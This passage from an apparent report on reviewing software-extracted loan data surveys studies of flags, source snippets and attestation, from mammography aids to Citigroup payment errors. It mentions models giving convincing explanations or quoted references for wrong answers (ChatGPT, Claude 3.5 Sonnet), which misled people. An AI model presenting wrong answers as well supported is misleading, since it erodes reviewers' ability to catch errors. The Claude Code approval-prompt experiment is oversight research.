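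The 25.8% miss rate is significantly higher than the 10.2% in the first experiment. Weighting the three rates by how often each situation occurred gives an overall miss rate of about 11.5%, so the boxes didn't improve detection. At these rates, the boxes would have needed to surround about 69% of the cancers to match the first experiment's 10.2%.

The experiments differed in length, which weakens the comparison. People in the second experiment looked at 5,000 pictures, few of which showed cancer, over five sessions, while those in the first looked at 1,000. Longer exposure to mostly healthy pictures may have made the second group less watchful, regardless of the boxes.

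Cancer was also much more common in pictures with a box (6.4%) than in those without one (0.5%). Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to over-reliance on the software, but some may be due to the ordinary low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. A lender would have the same problem under either explanation.

### Fewer misses but more false alarms

Later experiments in the same series made the task harder by using four kinds of cancer and four kinds of harmless lump. People had to report any lump and then say which type it was. The table shows the results for cancers when each type of lump appeared in 2% of the pictures.

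| | Cancers missed | False alarms in pictures with no lump |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes in the experiment | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Box around the cancer | 3.0% | – |
| Box elsewhere | 24.4% | 47.0% |
| No box on this picture | 16.3% | 32.2% |

This time, people missed fewer cancers in pictures without a box than people did in the experiment that used no boxes. Kunar and colleagues conclude that failed or absent marks lead to more misses than having no computer aid, but this result is evidence against that conclusion for absent marks.

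But false alarms more than doubled, which suggests people had started reporting lumps on weaker evidence. Together, the two changes imply that sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.0 in the experiment without boxes to about 1.4 on pictures without a box, though this is only approximate because it combines averages from different groups of people. The drop suggests that people got worse at telling unmarked cancers from healthy tissue, but that the miss rate didn't reflect this because they also reported lumps more often.

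When a box was in the wrong place, even people who noticed the cancer correctly called it a cancer 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box. A loan reviewer might similarly notice an odd amount in an unflagged field but decide not to correct it because the software had flagged something else.

In a loan file, the two kinds of failure correspond to a form with no flags and a form with a flag on the wrong field. People missed more cancers when there was no box in the easier experiment, but more when the box was in the wrong place in the harder one, so the results don't show which kind of form needs more careful checking.

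### Do professionals react in the same way?

Software marks on mammograms can also help radiologists detect more cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 with cancers that earlier screening had missed. The software marked the cancer in 16 of these 31 cases, but it also marked something in 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. With the marks, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of cancer cases, compared with 32.2% without. They also wanted further tests in 23.9% of readings of healthy women, up from 16.9%.

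Sensitivity, calculated with signal detection formulas, was about 0.5 both with and without the marks. The radiologists found more cancers because they called back more women overall, and the marks don't seem to have made them better at telling who had cancer. Over 80% of the healthy cases had marks, so a mark gave little information about where to look.

These overall figures can't show whether the radiologists missed more of the cancers that the software hadn't marked. Kunar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zheng in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses in unmarked areas, but that study included only a few radiologists.

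In the translation study, 24 professionals corrected the machine translations, with three people for each combination of language and highlight type. The published rates let us compare how much of the unhighlighted text translators with highlights changed with how much of the same text translators without highlights changed.

| Highlights from | Dutch: not shown → shown | Italian: not shown → shown |
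|---|---|---|
| Three professional translators | 11% → 6% | 3% → 8% |
| The model's own uncertainty | 12% → 8% | 4% → 11% |
| A model trained on marked errors | 12% → 7% | 4% → 14% |

The Dutch translators who could see the highlights changed much less text outside them than colleagues who couldn't, and slightly less inside them. This is what one would expect if highlights drew attention away from other text. But the Italian translators who could see the highlights changed more text both inside and outside them.

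Differences between individual translators may explain much of this. Each group had only three people, so one who habitually rewrites a lot can change the group's average considerably. Fewer edits could also mean fewer unnecessary ones. Sarti and colleagues found no large differences in the overall quality of the finished translations, so the Dutch figures are a reason for concern but don't prove that highlights caused people to miss errors.

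The highlights seemed to help with the planted errors. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who didn't. But no type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of them were slower with highlights on medical texts, while two thirds were faster with highlights on social media posts.

Most translators said the highlights had neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results for the planted errors suggest that at least some were wrong, so a lender can't rely on reviewers' own impressions of whether flags have changed how they check. Some translators said they noticed that the software had missed errors, so they ignored the highlights and went back to checking every sentence. Doing this protects against unflagged errors but gives up most of the benefit of the flags.

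### Number, colour or a simple flag?

None of these experiments directly compared a number with a colour. Vertanen and Kristensson used shades of red, Sarti and colleagues used two levels of highlight, and Kunar and colleagues used a box that was either present or absent. Bondi and colleagues cite research in which people found probabilities hard to interpret, and suggest that simple categories may be easier. Sarti and colleagues cite research in which users preferred more detailed highlights, but also work on translation and code review suggesting that too much information can overload people.

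Showing confidence scores as numbers may have another drawback. A simple flag leaves a high-scoring field unmarked, while a numeric display puts "0.99" next to it. If that field contains the wrong 4,850.00, the score gives the reviewer an explicit reason to accept it. She might miss more errors this way than with flags alone, but the experiments above didn't test this.

Marks placed directly on an image may attract too much attention. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, point out that a mark on a mammogram captures attention and covers some of the tissue. They tried a text message beside the image instead, and how certain the message sounded affected how well people found cancers. A lender should therefore test the wording of its warnings as well as their colour. "Check this amount" and "This amount may be wrong" could produce different results.

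Telling people that the software makes mistakes helps only if the warning is strong enough. In Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the drawbacks of computer marks made no difference. A stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were rarer. The experiments don't show whether such a warning would still work after months of checking forms.

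### Showing the flag but hiding the value

The software can also flag a field without showing its answer. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people, who looked at 80 of the difficult Serengeti photographs and said whether each showed an animal. Each photograph came with one of four messages: that the software had deferred, what it predicted, both or neither. The table shows how often people were right. The two approximate figures were calculated from the published averages.

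| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the software had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew the software had deferred but couldn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think these participants concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture, though the experiment didn't measure how long they looked.

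Seeing only the prediction reduced overall accuracy because people followed it more when it was wrong. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the software was right and lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the software was wrong. The photographs the software got wrong were also harder for people, so they were less sure of their own answers and more easily swayed.

But the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the software was wrong on half of them. If the same gains and losses applied at other error rates, hiding the prediction would help only when more than about 37% of the flagged answers were wrong. In the loan example, only 14% of the flagged values are wrong, so hiding them might do more harm than good. The effects would probably differ for printed amounts, though, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other tasks. In a form,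 hiding the value of a flagged field means asking the reviewer to re-key that field blind, which has other advantages and disadvantages.

The software had deferred every photograph in this experiment, although the participants didn't know that. The experiment therefore shows how people treat flagged items, but not whether they neglect unflagged ones.

### Showing flags after the first check

A reviewer can also check the whole form before she sees any flags. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing the computer's marks alongside a mammogram with showing them only after people had searched the image themselves. People missed fewer cancers overall when the marks came later, and they didn't raise more false alarms. Kunar also let people choose when to turn the marks on, but they seldom did, so a lender that shows flags only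 when reviewers press a button should expect many never to press it.

Showing the flags only after a first check could leave fewer errors. Suppose the reviewer first checks the loan files without flags and catches half of the 300 errors. The software then flags fields that contain 105 (70%) of the 150 remaining errors. If she catches 60% of those on a second look, 87 wrong values remain, compared with 114 when she sees the flags from the start. She catches 80% of the flagged errors either way, so the whole difference comes from the unflagged fields, where she catches 50% of the errors instead of 20%.

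This works only if she does the first check properly. If she knows that flags will follow, she may skim the form and wait for them, and the 27-error advantage will disappear. The second look also takes time, though only for the 1,500 flagged fields.

A lender can check whether its flags cover enough errors by having someone re-key a random sample of unflagged fields. In the example, a sample of 3,000 would contain about nine errors, which implies about 86 among all 28,500 unflagged fields. With 210 errors flagged, the estimated coverage is 71%, close to the true 70%. Re-keying would miss any errors that the typist and the software both made, so the estimate may be somewhat too high.

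A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Lonkar calculates that a lender needs to check about 2,995 fields and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. The lender needs to check more if errors cluster, for example because many of the pay slips come from the same employer.

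## Does showing the highlighted source help reviewers find errors?

A flag marks a box that may be wrong, but the reviewer still has to find the matching figure in the document. Source highlighting finds it for her. When she clicks the gross pay box, the screen outlines 4,350.00 on the pay slip, or shows a small picture of that part of the page (a snippet) next to the box, so she can compare the two at a glance. But software also produces the outline, so it can be in the wrong place, and even a correctly placed outline does not reveal every error.

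### How software finds the place on the page

Character recognition software records the page coordinates of a box around each word it reads. If the extraction step picks the word "4,350.00", the screen can outline that word's box. This doesn't work if the software has merged two neighbouring columns into one word or split an amount in two. A system like OCBC's also crops and straightens the scan before reading it, so the outline can appear in the wrong place on the original image unless the program reverses those steps exactly.

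A language model may return only text, with no position on the page to highlight. Designers can ask it for a short quotation with each value, such as "Gross pay 4,350.00", and have a program search the recognised text for those words. The search may find nothing because the model has tidied up the quotation, or it may find several matches, as on a January pay slip, where the month's gross pay and the year-to-date total are the same number.

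When numbers repeat in a source, a simple search for a value often fails to find the right one. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had two GPT models write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics, which contain many small, recurring numbers. Searching for each value linked it to the right table cell only 35.40% of the time for one model and 46.10% for the other. In the researchers' own method, SymGen, the model writes a cell's name instead of a number, and a program fills in the value from that cell. More than 99% of these references pointed to the right cell.

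Amounts on a pay slip repeat less often, so a simple search should work better there. A lender could still use the same approach by having the model return the ID number of a recognised word and a program copy that word into the form. The value and its outline would always match, but both would be wrong if the model chose the wrong word.

A vision-language model can also predict the region without character recognition, by giving the corners of a box as part of its answer. But it generates the coordinates the same way as the rest of the answer, so the box may be a line too low or surround an unrelated figure.

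Developers often score a predicted box P against the correct box G by their overlap, as Lonkar recommends:

overlap = (area shared by P and G) ÷ (area covered by P or G or both)

A high overlap score doesn't guarantee a useful snippet. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the same height but misses the leftmost 10 pixels. The overlap is 0.9, but if those pixels contain the 1 in 14,350.00, the reviewer sees 4,350.00. A box three times as wide as the correct one, showing the full amount and the label "Gross pay", scores only 0.33 but is more helpful.

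Designers also have to choose between highlighting where the software took its value and highlighting where the right value should be. Suppose the software enters 30,450.00, the total for the year so far, as gross monthly pay. Highlighting the source of that value outlines 30,450.00 on the slip, which matches the form even though the entry is wrong. If a separate step locates this month's gross pay without using the extracted value, it outlines 4,350.00, and the mismatch with the form is obvious. This step is in effect a second reading of the slip, so it won't help if it picks the same wrong column.

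### What a snippet shows for each kind of error

The table assumes a snippet cropped tightly around the place the software used.

| Error in the form | What the snippet shows | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay misread as 4,850.00 | 4,350.00 | The snippet |
| Year-to-date total entered as gross monthly pay | 30,450.00, as in the form | The column heading |
| Net pay entered as gross pay | 3,349.50, as in the form | The row label |
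| 3 July entered as 7 March | 03/07/2026 | The pay period elsewhere on the slip |
| Invented employer's name | An unreadable smudge, or nothing | The snippet, or a failed search for the name |
| Missing commission of 200.00 | Nothing | The full list of earnings |

Source highlighting helps most with misread digits, but only if the snippet is an image of the source. Some systems show a text quotation instead. If the character recognition software misread 4,350.00 as 4,850.00 and the extraction step worked from that text, the quotation also shows 4,850.00 and seems to confirm the error.

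Numbers from the wrong column are harder to catch because the snippet and the form agree. Widening the crop to include the row label can make this worse. The reviewer then sees "Gross pay 30,450.00", with the right label and a number that is on the slip, but the column heading is several lines up, outside the crop. She may notice that 30,450.00 is a lot for one month, but on the same applicant's February slip, the year-to-date total would be 8,700.00, a believable monthly salary. Outlining the number on the full page avoids the problem, as does a snippet that puts the column heading and row label beside the amount.

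Negation causes a similar problem in text documents, and it also caused trouble for the best model in the ultrasound study by Li and colleagues. If a link highlights the name of a condition but leaves out the preceding "no evidence of", the reviewer sees support for the wrong answer. On a pay slip, the missing words might be a note that an allowance is not part of gross pay.

When the software has converted a value wrongly, the information needed to spot the error is often outside the cropped image. It may be the pay period, which shows whether the day or the month comes first in a date, or a label at the top of a table marking the amounts as thousands.

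Quotations help catch invented values because a program can check them before a reviewer looks. If the extracted employer's name doesn't appear in the recognised text, the program can flag the field. However, the search will succeed if the model has extracted the wrong name from elsewhere on the slip, such as the payroll company's. Models can also give references for wrong data, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for the misplaced entries in the test by Stewart-Evans and colleagues.

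### Missing values and conflicting documents

Highlighting helps least when a value records that something is missing from the source, because there is no passage to highlight. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* recorded facts about datasets from 111 research papers and backed every positive graded value with a word-for-word passage, 729 in all. But one of its main findings was that 49 of 90 datasets did nothing about overlap between training and test data. The paper notes that such values "cannot be supported by a quotation", so it checked them by searching the full papers.

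Positive values could also be wrong even when they came with a passage. In one record, the values came from a sentence about a different dataset. A loan file could have the same error if the software took the income from the pay slip of the applicant's husband, and the snippet would still match the extracted figure exactly.

The review *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to explain the difficulty. If software says a maze has a way out and highlights the path, a person can check by following it. But a highlighted path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way out. Similarly, a snippet reading "Commission 200.00" proves that an empty commission box is wrong, but no snippet can prove that an empty box is right, so the reviewer still has to read through the slip.

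The software can shorten that job by highlighting in the other direction, marking every line on the slip that it has used in the form. An unmarked "Commission 200.00" would then stand out. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built a similar feature for summaries of medical notes, where holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that the summary covers. They kept these marks hidden by default to avoid overwhelming readers and didn't test whether the marks help people find omissions.

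A snippet from one document also can't show that another document contradicts it. If the slip gives net pay of 3,349.50 but the bank statement shows a salary payment of 2,949.50, the snippet from the slip will still match the form. To expose the conflict, the software has to show both amounts side by side, and it has to choose the right amounts to compare. In Lonkar's example of a payment notice, the invoice total should match the gross amount before deductions, not the net amount paid.

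### Two experiments with linked sources

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their links between summaries and source notes on 20 people, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council. Each person answered eight questions about medical notes, with the original note and a GPT-4 summary side by side. For half of the questions, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the related passage in the note. Four of the questions used summaries containing errors GPT-4 had actually made, and the other four used summaries that experts had verified.

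| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the summary had an error | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers when the summary was verified | 75% | 90% |
| Average time when the summary had an error | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

People were faster with links on both kinds of summary. The gain in accuracy on the verified summaries could be due to chance. The gain on the faulty ones is very large, but it comes from only 40 answers in each condition and four summaries. The questions were also designed to depend on a disagreement between the summary and the note, which isn't how a typical loan field is chosen.

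Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got a different result. They asked 60 people to decide whether reports of basketball games matched a table of statistics. Some reports had one wrong number, within two units of the right one. Each person checked two reports with links from the numbers to the table and two without. The links did not change how often people found the error, but they cut the average time by 20%.

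The results may differ because of how much people would have checked without links. The people checking basketball reports knew they were looking for an inconsistency and earned a reward for each correct answer, so they had good reason to look up the numbers either way. One of them said that it just took longer without links. The people reading medical notes were answering questions, and without links they seem to have relied on the summary. A loan reviewer used to accurate software is probably more like the people reading medical notes, since not reading enough seems to be a main reason reviewers miss errors in printed fields.

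The links also led to different places. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues created errors by replacing a reference to one table cell with a reference to another. If the links followed the new reference, the wrong number matched the cell it pointed to, and the only clue was that the cell belonged to another player or statistic, as with the year-to-date column. In the medical study, GPT-4 wrote the summary first and looked for related passages in a separate step, so a wrong statement could link to a passage that contradicted it. This may explain much of the difference, although the studies also used different tasks and documents.

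Doctors checked 159 of the medical links and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning from the passage, and 12 were wrong. Most of the wrong links came from errors in the summary, while others pointed to only part of the relevant text. The doctors took 10 to 25 minutes to check a summary of about 150 words and its links, so a lender couldn't have someone check every link before the reviewer uses it.

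Both experiments used written summaries of a source rather than forms filled in from one. Li and colleagues describe a screen that links each extracted field to the relevant text in the report, which they argue would save reviewers from rereading the whole report. But they didn't test the screen on reviewers. In the New York study by Neuse and colleagues, clinicians had either both the prefilled values and the notes they came from or neither, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Neither study measured how many errors reviewers missed with and without links.

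### When quoted evidence makes wrong answers convincing

A highlight might also make reviewers trust a wrong value more, because it looks like proof. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how different kinds of evidence affect judgement by asking 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claim, another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and a third saw the claim with a verdict and explanation written by ChatGPT.

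| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

ChatGPT's explanations and the passages seem equally helpful overall, and people took 1.01 minutes per claim with an explanation, compared with 2.53 minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted the wrong answer 65% of the time. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or reasoning were wrong.

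Overall accuracy would be a misleading way for a lender to compare explanations with passages, because the purpose of the review is to catch errors. Suppose ChatGPT had been right on 99% of the claims and everything else stayed the same. People with explanations would have been right about 86% of the time, and people with passages about 79%. But people with explanations would have caught only 35% of the errors, compared with 54% for people with passages.

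Si and colleagues also gave some people both the passages and an explanation that cited them. These people accepted wrong answers significantly less often than people who saw only an explanation, but they were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the passages.

These results suggest treating an outline on the document differently from a justification written by the model. The outline is more like the Wikipedia passages, because the reviewer looks at the original evidence and decides for herself. A sentence such as "The slip states gross pay of 4,850.00" is more like ChatGPT's explanation, because she can accept it without looking at the slip. The comparison is loose, since the Wikipedia passages came without an answer, while a loan reviewer sees the software's value next to the snippet.

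### Does cheaper checking outweigh the added trust?

Fok argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only as far as it lets them verify the answer. In only five of the 29 experiments Fok lists did explanations clearly help people working with an AI system do better than either people or the system alone. In all five, the explanations let people check the answer. In most of the others, the explanation showed which factors had influenced the system, for example by highlighting the words that made it suspect a review was fake. Knowing why the system suspected the review doesn't tell a person whether it is fake.

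The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and they presumably already knew the results. They say that highlighting text rarely allows checking, but that it does when the extracted passage answers a factual question and the source is trustworthy. A pay slip amount looks like such a case, but only if the snippet includes enough of the page to show what the amount means.

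There is some evidence that links can also add unearned confidence. In the basketball study, people felt 5% more confident with links but found no more errors. In the medical study, links made people much more accurate without significantly changing their confidence. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a statement look better supported than it is, and that easy access to single passages could discourage people from reading the rest.

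Like flags, snippets help only if they cover enough of the errors. In the hypothetical loan files, suppose the reviewer catches 50% of the 300 errors without snippets. With snippets, she checks more fields and catches 85% of the errors visible in them, but she trusts the snippets too much and catches only 30% of the others.

| Errors visible in the snippets | Caught | Wrong values left |
|---|---|---|
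| No snippets | 150 | 150 |
| 80 of 300 | 134 | 166 |
| 180 of 300 | 189 | 111 |
| 260 of 300 | 233 | 67 |

At these invented detection rates, reviewers find fewer errors with snippets than without them if fewer than about 109 of the errors are visible in the snippets. Tightly cropped snippets might still help if most of the errors are misread digits. If the software mostly reads the digits correctly but takes them from the wrong place, as newer systems often do, the snippets need to include row labels and column headings.

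The evidence so far favors using links to the source to speed up checking. Links saved time in both experiments that tested them, and neither found that people missed more errors with them. The clearest harm came from written explanations, which let people skip the source. But the evidence doesn't settle how well reviewers catch wrong-column errors after months of routine work, when they have seen thousands of snippets that match the form.

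### An evidence packet for each field

Lonkar proposes going beyond a snippet and giving the reviewer what he calls an evidence packet for each extracted value. It contains:

- the extracted value and the exact characters printed on the page
- the location of those characters
- any rule used to convert them
- the row, column or person that the value belongs to
- the confidence score
- the results of any consistency checks

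His example is a payroll payment on a company's bank statement, printed as "(480,000.00)" in the column for money going out. Suppose the software records it as a positive amount. A tight snippet shows the right digits, so the reviewer may overlook the lost minus sign. The packet also shows the column and the running balance, which fell from 2,610,250.00 to 2,130,250.00 after the payment, so the amount must be negative. The reviewer can tell whether the software misread a character, lost the sign when it converted the amount, or used the wrong column. She can also reject the software's interpretation without deleting the original evidence.

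Lonkar would have the system send any important field without evidence to a person instead of accepting it automatically. He also defines two measures of the links. Evidence coverage is the share of required fields that have a valid link, and evidence precision is the share of links that overlap the correct region by more than a set amount. If software linked 29,400 of the 30,000 values in the loan files and 28,500 of those links were right, coverage would be 98% and precision about 97%. A serious weakness could still go unnoticed if many of the 900 bad links belonged to the 300 wrong values, so a lender should also measure precision separately for values that turn out to be wrong.

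The packet could become too much to read, since these seven or more items for each of 30 fields would give reviewers over 200 items to check in one loan file. Lonkar doesn't prescribe a screen design. A lender could show the image with its row label and column heading first and keep the rest behind a button, though reviewers may seldom press it, as with the optional marks in Kunar's experiment.

Lonkar's proposal is theoretical, and he hasn't tested it on reviewers. He says a test should measure, among other things, how often reviewers accept wrong values and how often they change right ones. A lender could plant the same errors in old loan files and randomly assign reviewers to see the plain page, tight snippets or fuller packets. The errors should include year-to-date totals, missing commissions and conflicts with the bank statement, because a test with only misread digits would make tight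 snippets look better than they are.

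## Does attesting to every field make reviewers check it?

Good evidence beside each value helps only if the reviewer looks at it. A lender can try to make sure she does by requiring attestation, where the reviewer records that she has checked a field. She usually does this with a tick or a click, so the lender has a complete record of attestations but can't easily tell how much checking she did.

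### What each record proves

In the earlier gross pay example, the box has 4,850.00 where the slip has 4,350.00. A lender could ask the reviewer to attest to this value in at least five ways.

| Form of attestation | What the record proves | How she can complete it without reading the slip |
|---|---|---|
| One signature for the whole file | Someone using her login signed at a certain time | Scroll to the end and sign |
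| A tick for each field | A click occurred beside each field | Tick her way down the column |
| A button that unlocks once she opens the source | The source was on her screen | Open the image and close it again |
| A typed reason | Someone typed some text | Paste the same phrase every time |
| A retyped value | Someone entered those characters | Copy 4,850.00 from the box |

Retyping a field amounts to blind re-keying if the screen hides the software's value. The reviewer's entry is then good evidence that she read the slip, though she may have misread it. If the value stays visible, copying it is easier than finding it on the slip, and a reviewer who copies it will repeat any error the software made.

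Timestamps add a little information about whether a reviewer checked the fields. A reviewer who ticks 30 fields in 15 seconds can't have compared 30 values with a document. But slow ticking doesn't prove that she compared them, because she may have paused for something else, such as a phone call.

If she never finds an error without comparing the value with the document, then

detection rate = (share of wrong fields she compares) × (share of errors she catches when she compares)

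Suppose she ticks all 30,000 fields in the hypothetical loan files, but compares only half of them with the documents and catches 90% of the errors in that half. She finds 135 of the 300 errors. The other 165 wrong values stay in the data, each with a tick beside it. Ticking improves the data only if it makes her compare more fields or compare them more carefully. The completion rate is 100% here, but it doesn't measure how many fields she compared or how carefully she compared them.

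### What hospitals learned from prescribing alerts

Hospitals have used screens that require a response for decades. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, the prescribing software shows an alert, which she must either override or resolve by changing the order. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, and found an overall override rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found a rate of 90%.

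The override rate has stayed high for about 20 years. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The paper cites early studies with override rates of 58% to 95% and recent ones with rates of 91% to 96%.

These figures measure how often people click past a warning, not how many dangers they miss. Suppose five of 100 alerts matter and doctors override 90. The ten they act on could include all five or none. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of alerts overridden inappropriately ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range for a useful average. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

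The reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts didn't help the reviewers much either, because stock phrases such as "Will monitor", which explain little, were among the most common. If a lender made reviewers type a reason for accepting each value, they would probably enter a stock phrase such as "matches slip" thousands of times.

Frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also overlook the alerts that matter, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Ticking every field could make reviewers form a similar habit of ticking without checking, and faster, because an alert appears only when the software has found a possible problem, while a tick is required even when there is no reason to suspect an error. In the loan files, 29,700 of the 30,000 ticks would be for values that were already correct.

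Doctors do accept some kinds of alerts, however. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrowly targeted warning about common painkillers, for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process these drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the rate did not change significantly between 2020 and 2024.

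They also seem to have considered the individual patient. They accepted only 40% of alerts about patients who had used such painkillers before, while the published counts imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. A doctor may reasonably worry less about a drug that the patient has already taken, so many of the overrides could have been deliberate. This is some evidence that people keep responding to a prompt if it usually concerns something that matters.

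### Programmers approving an AI agent's commands

Makers of AI agents have a similar problem with approval prompts, and one of them, Anthropic, has measured how many dangerous actions people catch. Its programming agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

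Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the 97% has the same weakness as the override rates. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who ticks 30 fields per loan file would reach 50 ticks during the second file. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the start. Prompt fatigue also can't explain why the early rate was so low.

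A loan reviewer would probably do better than 13.6%. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and the prompts interrupted it, while checking values is the reviewer's main job. The testers also knew the project wasn't their own. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it published the figures to explain why it was making an automatic check the default instead of the prompts.

That automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that it let through, so adding human approval would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

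Users pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake, but they usually have to read it to do so. A lender might likewise get reviewers to think more by asking them one question, such as whether 4,350.00 is the applicant's gross pay for a full month, than by having them tick 30 boxes, though the experiment did not test this.

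People also get rid of prompts when they can. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed the permission system or told the program not to ask again about a type of command. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and did so more often as they gained experience. Growing trust and improvements in the product are possible reasons. A lender wouldn't let its reviewers switch the ticks off, but they could still tab through them without reading the fields.

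### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Banks often require a second or third person to approve a payment. Two mistakes at Citigroup show how this attestation by colleagues can fail.

In August 2020, Citigroup was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders US$7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent them US$894 million, repaying a loan that was not due until 2023 (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022).

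The federal trial court in New York explained in 2021 how this happened. One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. To pay the interest, the staff entered the transaction in the loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They meant to keep the principal, the amount originally borrowed, in the bank by sending it to an internal account. That required entries in three fields, but they completed only one, which all three people believed was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning didn't alert them to the mistake.

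The court also ruled that the lenders who had refused to return about US$500 million could keep it. An appeals court ruled for Citigroup in September 2022, and Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records settlements with all ten remaining lenders that December. The appeal concerned who was entitled to the money, so it doesn't change the account of what went wrong on the screen.

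The three approvals were no better than one because all three people had misunderstood the software in the same way. Each of them could have inspected the screen carefully and still approved it. A tick beside every field would not have helped, since the staff thought the two empty fields were meant to be empty. A plain statement of how much money was about to leave the bank might have helped.

The people involved at Citigroup misunderstood what the software would do with their entries. Nobody there copied a figure wrongly or overlooked a difference between a form and its source, so the case offers little evidence about misread documents.

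### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup's other mistake involved a prefilled field, which makes it more like confirm-or-correct review. Gandel and Franklin (2025) report in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* that the mistake began in mid-March 2024, when a sanctions filter blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system.

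The bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee didn't delete them, and a second official assigned to check the transaction approved it. The bank processed it at the start of the next business day and credited the client's account with $81 trillion.

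About 90 minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry after several hours. No money left Citigroup. *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes the bank as saying there was "no impact to the bank or our client".

Comparing $81 trillion with $280 would have exposed the error immediately. The second official therefore either didn't compare them or couldn't read the amount properly on a screen that people familiar with the incident called cumbersome. The published account doesn't show which. Habit seems unlikely to explain the mistake, because staff rarely used the screen.

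The third employee found the error by looking at account balances, which the entry had affected, rather than by approving the entry again. A lender makes a similar check when it compares the income on a pay slip with the salary payments on a bank statement. But an $81 trillion error is easy to see in almost any total, while an extra 500.00 on one applicant's monthly income would not stand out in a lender's accounts.

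The zeros also differed from an extraction error in that they were a default the user always had to remove, while an extracted value is usually right and looks like it belongs on the slip. The case shows that two people can pass an absurd amount, but it doesn't show how often reviewers would accept a plausible one.

Neither incident gives a detection rate for second-person approval, because calculating one also requires a count of the errors that approvers caught, and those don't usually appear in newspapers or court judgments. Citigroup recorded ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive count for the industry.

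### A required action that reduced errors

The best evidence for required confirmation comes from a different hospital problem. Clinicians with several patients' records open sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, estimated how often this happened by counting orders that a clinician placed, promptly withdrew and then placed again for another patient.

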